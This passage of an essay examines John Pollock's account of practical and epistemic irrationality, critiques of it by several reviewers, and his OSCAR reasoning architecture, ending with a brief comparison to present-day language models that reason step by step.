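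Pollock therefore starts with states that need no concepts, such as hunger, thirst, fatigue and pain, which affect situation-liking directly. As the agent learns about the world, conditioning attaches liking and disliking to some of its beliefs. A child who burns a finger comes to dislike the thought of touching a flame. Democracy would acquire its value in the same way, through a long chain of associations. Pollock calls conditioning a crude mechanism and says psychologists had good reason to stop using it to explain everything, but he sees no other way for value to pass from bodily states to beliefs.

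Recent work gives some support to the central role of feeling. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a post about his 2025 book on explaining action, Carruthers argues that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all decision making, and that common-sense explanations in terms of belief and desire miss this. His claim is weaker than Pollock's, because feelings could enter into every decision without being the ultimate source of everything people value.

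### Why people don't override what they know is wrong

Conditioning creates likings whether or not they are sensible, and Pollock traces irrationality to this. In *Irrationality and cognition*, he tries to understand rational thought by asking how people can be irrational at all. His main example, as Diego Machuca reports it in a 2010 review of the book containing the chapter, is a compulsive smoker who knows the effects of smoking. The smoker has enough time to think and concludes by explicit reasoning that smoking the cigarette is a bad idea, but a shortcut inclines the smoker towards it, and the smoker lights it.

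The theory of action in *Cognitive Carpentry* helps explain how this can happen. As Hitchcock describes it, the agent always does what it most wants at the moment, so reasoning can prevent an action only by changing what the agent wants. In a fully rational agent, concluding that a goal was unsuitable would end the desire for it, but Pollock notes that people aren't like that. A person can still crave a cigarette after reading the mortality figures, even though the same person would stop believing that two lines differ in length after measuring them and finding them equal.

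Hitchcock disagrees with Pollock here and thinks an agent needs some way to act against its strongest desire, as well as ways to weaken it. Someone rationing food in an emergency may have a fierce desire to eat and only a weak desire to wait, but it would be rational for them to wait even while ravenous. If people can do this, the smoker's failure is a failure to use that ability, and the craving itself need not be irrational.

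Pollock blames the smoker's trouble on evolution, which, in Machuca's summary, failed to properly merge the mechanism that conditions people to like things with the one for reasoning explicitly about expected value. But a looser connection between the two may sometimes be good design. An agent that could argue itself out of hunger or pain might do so because of a bad argument, and die. A designer would want reasoning to override a craving for nicotine but not thirst, and it isn't obvious how to allow the first without risking the second.

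Pollock changed his description of what goes wrong in practical irrationality. In the abstract for a conference talk, *Irrationality and cognition*, he attributed it to the difficulty of overriding conditioned feature-likings. In the abstract of the later published chapter with the same title, he attributed it to the difficulty of overriding "built-in shortcut modules". The two descriptions may be closer than they look, since the mechanism that conditions people could be built in even though the liking for cigarettes is learned. But the later wording also covers innate urges and snap judgments of probability, neither of which is a conditioned liking. It is also harder to test, because one can describe almost any quick response as a shortcut.

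### From bad choices to bad beliefs

In both abstracts, Pollock traces irrational belief to the same source. His argument depends on people being "reflexive cognizers", able to think about their own thinking and redirect it. They can decide to check a calculation, look for more evidence or drop a subject. Because these are actions, practical cognition governs them, so whatever distorts practical cognition can also distort belief. For example, the smoker might leave a leaflet about lung disease unread and dwell on a grandfather who smoked until he was ninety. The craving then leads indirectly to the belief that smoking is fairly safe, by affecting what the smoker chooses to think about.

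Pollock argued earlier that deciding what to believe can't be a case of deciding what to do, because each decision would require earlier beliefs. That argument is compatible with people redirecting their own thinking, as long as they form most beliefs by a default process, without deciding anything. Redirecting is an optional addition to that process. Pollock concludes that most of the rules of rationality that philosophers have proposed describe only the default process, and that someone who thinks about their own thinking can be perfectly rational in breaking them.

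Pollock also concludes that a theory of rationality is descriptive, and that its "normativity" reflects people's tendency to want to correct the mistakes they notice in their own thinking. Trent Dougherty, another reviewer of the book, says he can't tell whether Pollock means to reduce the norms to a fact about psychology. If Pollock does, his account works well for the smoker, who wants to do better but wants the cigarette more. It works less well for someone who notices a mistake and doesn't want to correct it, because most people would say that this person ought to correct it, and a description of what people usually want doesn't explain why.

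### Can one failure explain all irrationality?

According to Dougherty, Pollock holds that practical irrationality is always a failure to override a shortcut that one rationally believes is mistaken. Dougherty calls this thesis bold and under-argued. Pollock's evolutionary explanation is that the shortcuts are older than conscious thought and work poorly with it, and Dougherty adds that supporting this would take a lot of empirical research.

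One of Pollock's own examples is awkward for the thesis. In *Evaluative Cognition*, he says that he always enjoys skiing when he goes, yet knowing this gives him no desire to go, and he calls that a mark of irrationality. His reasoning should have produced a desire and didn't, so there is no unruly desire for him to override. It would be better to say that reasoning is poorly connected to desire in both directions, since people often can't reason themselves out of desires they think they shouldn't have or into desires they think they should. This fits Pollock's story about a botched merger, though not his emphasis on overriding. If we said instead that a module had produced indifference to skiing, every failure to act on a good reason would count as a failure to override something, and the thesis would explain very little.

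Explicit reasoning can also be at fault. Hitchcock suggests that evolution may have left useless or harmful remnants in human reasoning. If so, some errors come from the process that is supposed to correct them. Pollock could reply that someone who follows the rules built into human beings is rational by human standards, even if a better-designed agent would use other rules. That reply would save his thesis by narrowing what counts as irrational. The decision-science students who ranked Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller raise the same problem. If they never suspected their answer was wrong, they didn't fail to override something they believed to be mistaken, so on Dougherty's reading of Pollock they made an error without being irrational.

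Donald Davidson offers a different explanation in *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (2004). He argues that a person can accept each of two contradictory propositions without ever accepting the contradiction, because the mind contains several semi-independent structures of beliefs, desires and emotions. This suits self-deception, where both sides may be elaborate and well reasoned. Someone can keep careful accounts of a failing business and also believe, for reasons they could explain at length, that it will recover. To explain this, Pollock would have to find a shortcut in the background, perhaps a conditioned liking for the business that keeps its owner from comparing the accounts with that belief. He might find one in many cases, but much of the explanation would still depend on the separation between the beliefs, and his theory of shortcuts does little to explain why people can keep such beliefs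 apart for so long.

The thesis is most convincing for people like the smoker, who knowingly act against their better judgment. Extending it to beliefs through the control of attention is plausible and gives psychologists something to look for, but applying it to all cases goes well beyond what the argument supports.

### Is Pollock's rational agent a monster?

Hitchcock complains that the model is solipsistic, egoistic and unsocial. These charges concern what an agent likes and whom it deals with, and perfect overriding wouldn't change either. By "solipsistic" he means that the agent has no provision for talking with others. This charge is the easiest to answer. In *The Theoretical Basis*, Pollock lets the agent form desires for knowledge that it can't get just by thinking, and he mentions asking someone as one way to satisfy them. The model therefore allows for questions and answers, though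 Pollock doesn't say how two agents would argue a matter out.

Hitchcock's charge of egoism is more fundamental. He accepts that an agent's likings can concern other people, as when parents like a situation better because their baby is well. But he objects that, in Pollock's theory, the baby's health matters only because the parents happen to care about it. If they were indifferent, the theory would give no grounds for calling them irrational, so he concludes that Pollock's rational agent is, "morally speaking", a monster.

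Pollock's theory is less selfish than a simple pursuit of good feelings. It adds up liking only until the agent dies, but it also corrects for false beliefs. Parents who have made a valid will are therefore in a more likable situation than parents whose will is void, even if none of them ever finds out. Pollock also suggests that evolution may have produced built-in responses to property, revenge and the moral side of a situation. He thinks this is feasible because an agent's own nature stays the same wherever it lives, so a designer can give it concepts of itself and of similar agents without tying it to one environment. He admits it remains to be seen whether such crude tools could produce more complex social feelings.

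This explains why most parents care about their babies, but it still gives no grounds for criticising those who don't. Pollock could accept that and deny that it is a fault in a theory of rationality, since we can call indifferent parents cruel without calling them irrational. He could also go a little further, because he remarks that moral constraints presumably solve coordination problems. If agents in a society do better when they all accept certain constraints, a designer has a reason to build those constraints into all of them, whatever each one likes. But the designer would then be judging the agents by how well they do together, whereas Pollock evaluates plans by the liking of one agent at a time. To answer the charge that the model is unsocial, he would also need to explain how a family or a committee can adopt a plan, and whose situation-liking should count when its members disagree.

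## Building artificial agents: from OSCAR to systems of 2025 and 2026

Pollock meant his theory as instructions for building an agent, and he spent more than twenty years trying to build one. An engineer who follows *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* has to give the agent modules, even if its hardware is fast, and the ability to reason about situations that no module fits.

Nearly all the planning programs of Pollock's day lacked such reasoning. They used some version of a scheme called STRIPS, in which a person lists the conditions each action needs and the facts it will make true or false. The program then searches for a series of actions that reaches the goal, without working out for itself what the actions would do. As Pollock points out in *Planning Agents*, feeding a cat makes it slightly heavier, which nobody would normally bother to list. If the cat is balanced on a board that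 will collapse under a little more weight, a program with the usual list will feed it anyway. Longer lists wouldn't solve this, because every action has countless effects, and the person would have to solve the planning problem first to know which ones to include.

Most planners were also designed as if they had all the relevant facts. Pollock thought this assumption was preposterous. Someone who wants to adopt a kitten knows a little about a few kittens and nothing about the rest, yet can still choose one. An agent with such incomplete knowledge has to reason defeasibly.

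### Which agents have to think like people?

Pollock didn't think every artificial agent needed this much. He distinguished anthropomorphic agents, which directly help people make decisions and process information, from goal-oriented agents, which carry out narrow tasks. A program that advises a doctor has to reach conclusions that people would consider rational, while a robot that sorts parcels can use almost any method that gets them sorted. On his project page, Pollock says that OSCAR is for anthropomorphic agents. They should imitate human rationality but need not duplicate it, so a designer may still build in modus tollens.

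Pollock doubts that anyone could devise a score for how rationally an agent thinks, which one would need in order to erase the distinction by treating rational thought as just another goal. Even if someone did, the score wouldn't explain what rationality is, because scoring the agent would mean assessing its individual decisions and conclusions, which already requires a standard for them.

This fits poorly with his 1993 argument, which judges a whole system of cognition by its results. A system could do well by that standard over a lifetime and still give a doctor terrible advice in a particular case. The distinction also matters less when the task is difficult. Pollock's examples of agents that need sophisticated planning include a rover exploring a largely unknown planet. The rover doesn't advise anyone, but it will keep meeting situations that its designers didn't foresee. For an engineer,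 the predictability of the surroundings may matter more than whether the agent works for people or alongside them.

### How OSCAR reasons

OSCAR starts from a program that proves theorems in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". The program uses natural deduction, which builds a proof from small, textbook-style inferences. The defeasible reasoner is built on top of this program. Engineers extend OSCAR by adding inference schemes, which are rules about what it may conclude from given premises. Each defeasible scheme has a strength between 0 and 1.

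The program reasons forwards from what it is given and backwards from the questions it has to answer. From "P and Q", it immediately concludes P and Q separately. If it also combined conclusions automatically, it would join them into pairs, then join the pairs, and never stop. It therefore combines P and Q only when doing so would help answer a question. In a complete agent, practical cognition would supply the questions, so the agent would spend its time on matters that affect what it does.

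This turned out to be efficient. Geoff Sutcliffe, a founder of a large library of problems for theorem provers, chose 212 problems and had OSCAR compete with Otter, a leading prover, on the same hardware. Pollock reports in a 2008 conference paper, *OSCAR*, that his system was on average 40 times faster. It proved 16 theorems that Otter couldn't, while Otter proved three that OSCAR couldn't. The contest is good evidence that OSCAR's deductive engine works well, but it didn't test defeasible reasoning.

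Defeasible reasoning is harder to program because of Church's theorem, which shows that no procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows in first-order logic. As a result, no procedure can always determine whether there is a good objection to an inference, and a program that waited until it had ruled out every objection might wait forever. OSCAR therefore builds arguments first, then works out which ones survive the objections found so far. Further reasoning may turn up an objection that leads it to withdraw a conclusion, even without new information. Pollock calls such reasoning "doubly defeasible".

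A lottery shows why it is hard to decide which arguments survive. If a fair lottery has a million tickets, an agent has an excellent reason to think that any particular ticket will lose. The same reason applies to every ticket, but one has to win. The arguments defeat one another, so the agent should withhold belief about each ticket, just as it should when Jones and Smith disagree about the rain.

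If the agent knows about the lottery only from a newspaper, it could combine its million conclusions to infer that no ticket will win, and so the newspaper must be wrong. That would be absurd, but Pollock admits in *OSCAR*, a longer overview with almost the same title, that his 1986 theory couldn't prevent it. Under his 1995 theory, the agent considers every consistent way of choosing which arguments to keep, and accepts an argument only if it is kept in all of them. Each choice rejects the argument about at least one ticket, so the combined argument against the newspaper always fails.

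### A belief withdrawn and restored

In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, Pollock prints the steps OSCAR took on several small problems. In one, OSCAR has to decide whether an object called Fred is red, and it needs support of at least 0.5 to answer yes. Pollock has told it that the probability that Fred is red is at most 0.8 when Fred looks red through red-tinted glasses, and at most 0.7 when Fred looks red under red lights.

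| New information | Support for "Fred is red" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fred looks red | 0.98 | OSCAR adopts the belief |
| The observer put on red-tinted glasses earlier | 0.6 | OSCAR keeps it |
| The lights were red earlier | 0.4 | OSCAR withdraws it |
| The lights stopped being red before Fred appeared | 0.6 | OSCAR adopts it again |

To turn a probability into a strength, OSCAR subtracts 0.5 and doubles the result, so 0.8 becomes 0.6 and 0.7 becomes 0.4. When the glasses and the lights both cast doubt on the observation, OSCAR uses the lower figure.

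OSCAR also has to work out whether the lights were still red when Fred appeared. By default, it assumes that things stay as they were, but with less confidence as time passes. In the *Planning Agents* version of this rule, the strength of the assumption is 2ρ^t − 1, where t is the time elapsed. Pollock sets ρ at 0.999, so the strength reaches zero after about 693 units of time. In this problem the lights were red at time 1 and not red at time 8, and Fred appeared at time 10. The formula gives 0.982 for the lights still being red and 0.996 for their not being red, so OSCAR goes with the more recent information.

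Pollock argues that an agent couldn't learn this assumption from experience. To discover that objects tend to keep their colours, it would have to examine the same object twice, but it recognises objects partly by properties such as colour. So it has to assume some stability before it can investigate which properties are stable.

The example is also a partial answer to the objection that an agent can't monitor its modules without a lot of computation. Once OSCAR believes that Fred is red, it applies the rule for distrusting the observation whenever a relevant fact turns up, but it doesn't search everything it knows for one.

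Deciding which facts are relevant is surprisingly difficult. Someone who was born in the first second of the twentieth century and isn't wearing rose-coloured glasses still fits the description "born in that second or wearing rose-coloured glasses". Nearly everyone who fits it is wearing the glasses, and so can't trust their eyes to judge whether something is red. Under a careless rule, this person shouldn't trust theirs either. Pollock excludes such descriptions by requiring facts to be "projectible", but he admits that nobody has an adequate theory of which facts are. His program accepts simple statements, their negations, and combinations of these joined by "and".

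### What Pollock had built by 2008

Pollock gave OSCAR its observation of Fred as a line of text. In the 2008 conference paper, he says the architecture has been running since the early 1990s, but he calls it "the skeleton of an agent" and says it still needs sensors, limbs and more inference schemes. He considered sensors and limbs beyond his expertise and hoped to work with roboticists. He also thought vision would probably be much harder to build than reasoning. The human visual system combines images over time before reasoning starts, so a passenger in a car passing a fence with narrow slits can see what is behind it, though someone standing still can't.

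The working parts included schemes for reasoning about perception, change, causes and probabilities. Pollock gives the example of Bernard, whose symptoms suggest a 0.6 probability of a disease. A positive result on one test would raise this to 0.8, and on another to 0.75. Bernard tests positive on both. Probability theory alone permits any answer from 0 to 1, but Pollock proved a principle that gives a reasonable default. If a is the starting probability and r and s are the probabilities after each test alone, the default is rs(1 − a) / [a(1 − r − s) + rs]. For Bernard this is 0.24 / 0.27, or 0.889, as Pollock (2007) reports in *OSCAR*, a short symposium paper. The longer overview gives 0.923, which doesn't match the formula.

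OSCAR could also make simple plans by reasoning about them. When told that it was in a library and needed to know the time, it planned to go to the clock and read it. Pollock says this planner was "not particularly impressive" and about as good as UCPOP, the existing program he had modelled it on. He was still working on a planner that would weigh probabilities against values, as his theory of choice requires.

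He had a good test for such a planner. There are 300 blocks on a table, half of them greasy, and each has its own button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. The planner can press buttons 300 times in total. A press costs $2, and each block removed earns $100. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but only one time in ten with a greasy one. Looking at the table costs $1 and won't reveal which blocks are greasy. Most people quickly see that they should press each button once and never look. The first press on a block is worth $53 on average, while another press on a block that stayed put is worth only $8, because that block must be greasy.

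When Pollock last surveyed the existing planners, they couldn't represent this problem. They required a separate probability for each block with every possible set of blocks still on the table, more than 2^300 probabilities in all. People evidently manage without them, though we can't tell from their quick answers whether they reason or use a shortcut.

OSCAR also couldn't think about its own thinking, so it couldn't serve as a test of Pollock's explanation of irrational belief. According to the longer overview, this ability would have let an agent change the order of its mental tasks or set aside a proof that looked suspicious.

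The largest gap was in the modules. The symposium paper includes quick-and-inflexible modules among the sources of new conclusions in OSCAR's main loop, and the conference paper says that engineers could add existing AI systems as modules without changing them. But neither paper, nor the longer overview, describes a module that anyone had added. OSCAR was a test of Pollock's theory of reasoning, but not of the division of labour between reasoning and modules. The example of Fred comes closest to testing that division, because in it reasoning corrects an input that reasoning didn't produce.

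Pollock also seems to have wanted fewer modules than his theory allows. He suggests rewriting existing AI systems as inference schemes where possible, so that they no longer operate as "black boxes". He rejects a separate planning module because someone who plans to make a peanut butter sandwich may discover halfway through that they don't know where the peanut butter is, and have to stop and find out. This is a good argument for flexibility, but his reason for having modules was that flexible thinking is often too slow. He concedes that researchers regarded his kind of planning as "hopelessly inefficient", and he could only hope that probabilities and values would help guide its search.

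### Is learning only a module?

In *Planning Agents*, Pollock objects to the idea that only agents that learn are truly rational. Some researchers held that agents that don't learn merely do what their makers tell them. Pollock replies that a learning agent is also running a program, just one that learns.

He then argues that machine learning is "best viewed as a Q&I module" for induction, which generalises from examples, and abduction, which infers the best explanation of the evidence. Machine learning is meant to give an agent general knowledge about the world, but an agent that could do both kinds of inference explicitly could acquire the same knowledge from what it perceives. Machine learning might be faster, but Pollock says that this "remains to be shown". He thinks a sophisticated reasoner could, in principle, do anything a learning program can.

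This compares existing programs with a reasoner that nobody had built. The 2008 list of OSCAR's inference schemes doesn't include induction or abduction. Even if such a reasoner is possible, an engineer has to know whether anyone can write down all the rules it needs.

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. By 2025, developers were also rewarding them for correct answers, and many models had learned to write out intermediate steps before answering. Each step builds on earlier ones, and a model can reject a step it wrote earlier. This process looks much more like Pollock's explicit reasoning than like a module. If it is explicit reasoning, then learning can produce the reasoner itself as well as quick judgments for a reasoner to check.

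Pollock could reply that he was describing the parts of a finished agent, however they arose. Training could produce reasoning in a machine, as evolution did in humans. This reply would preserve his distinction between modules and reasoning but weaken his advice to engineers to analyse human inference and program the rules one by one.

Language models also complicate Pollock's claim that reasoning should have the last word. A model produces each piece of text, including its reasoning, by a fast process that nobody can follow by reading the output. The reasoning meant to correct its quick judgments is therefore a series of such judgments, and a bias in the network could affect both the first answer and the attempt to check it. Extra reasoning should override the first answer only on the kinds of question where it improves accuracy. Developers can measure this by comparing a model's immediate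 answers with its reasoned ones.

Some commercial systems use a separate program to decide whether a question needs a quick answer or a longer, reasoned one. Pollock's agent would start with the quick answer and reason further if it had grounds for doubt. Choosing in advance saves time, but if the program mistakes a hard question for an easy one, the quick answer stands unless the user notices the mistake.
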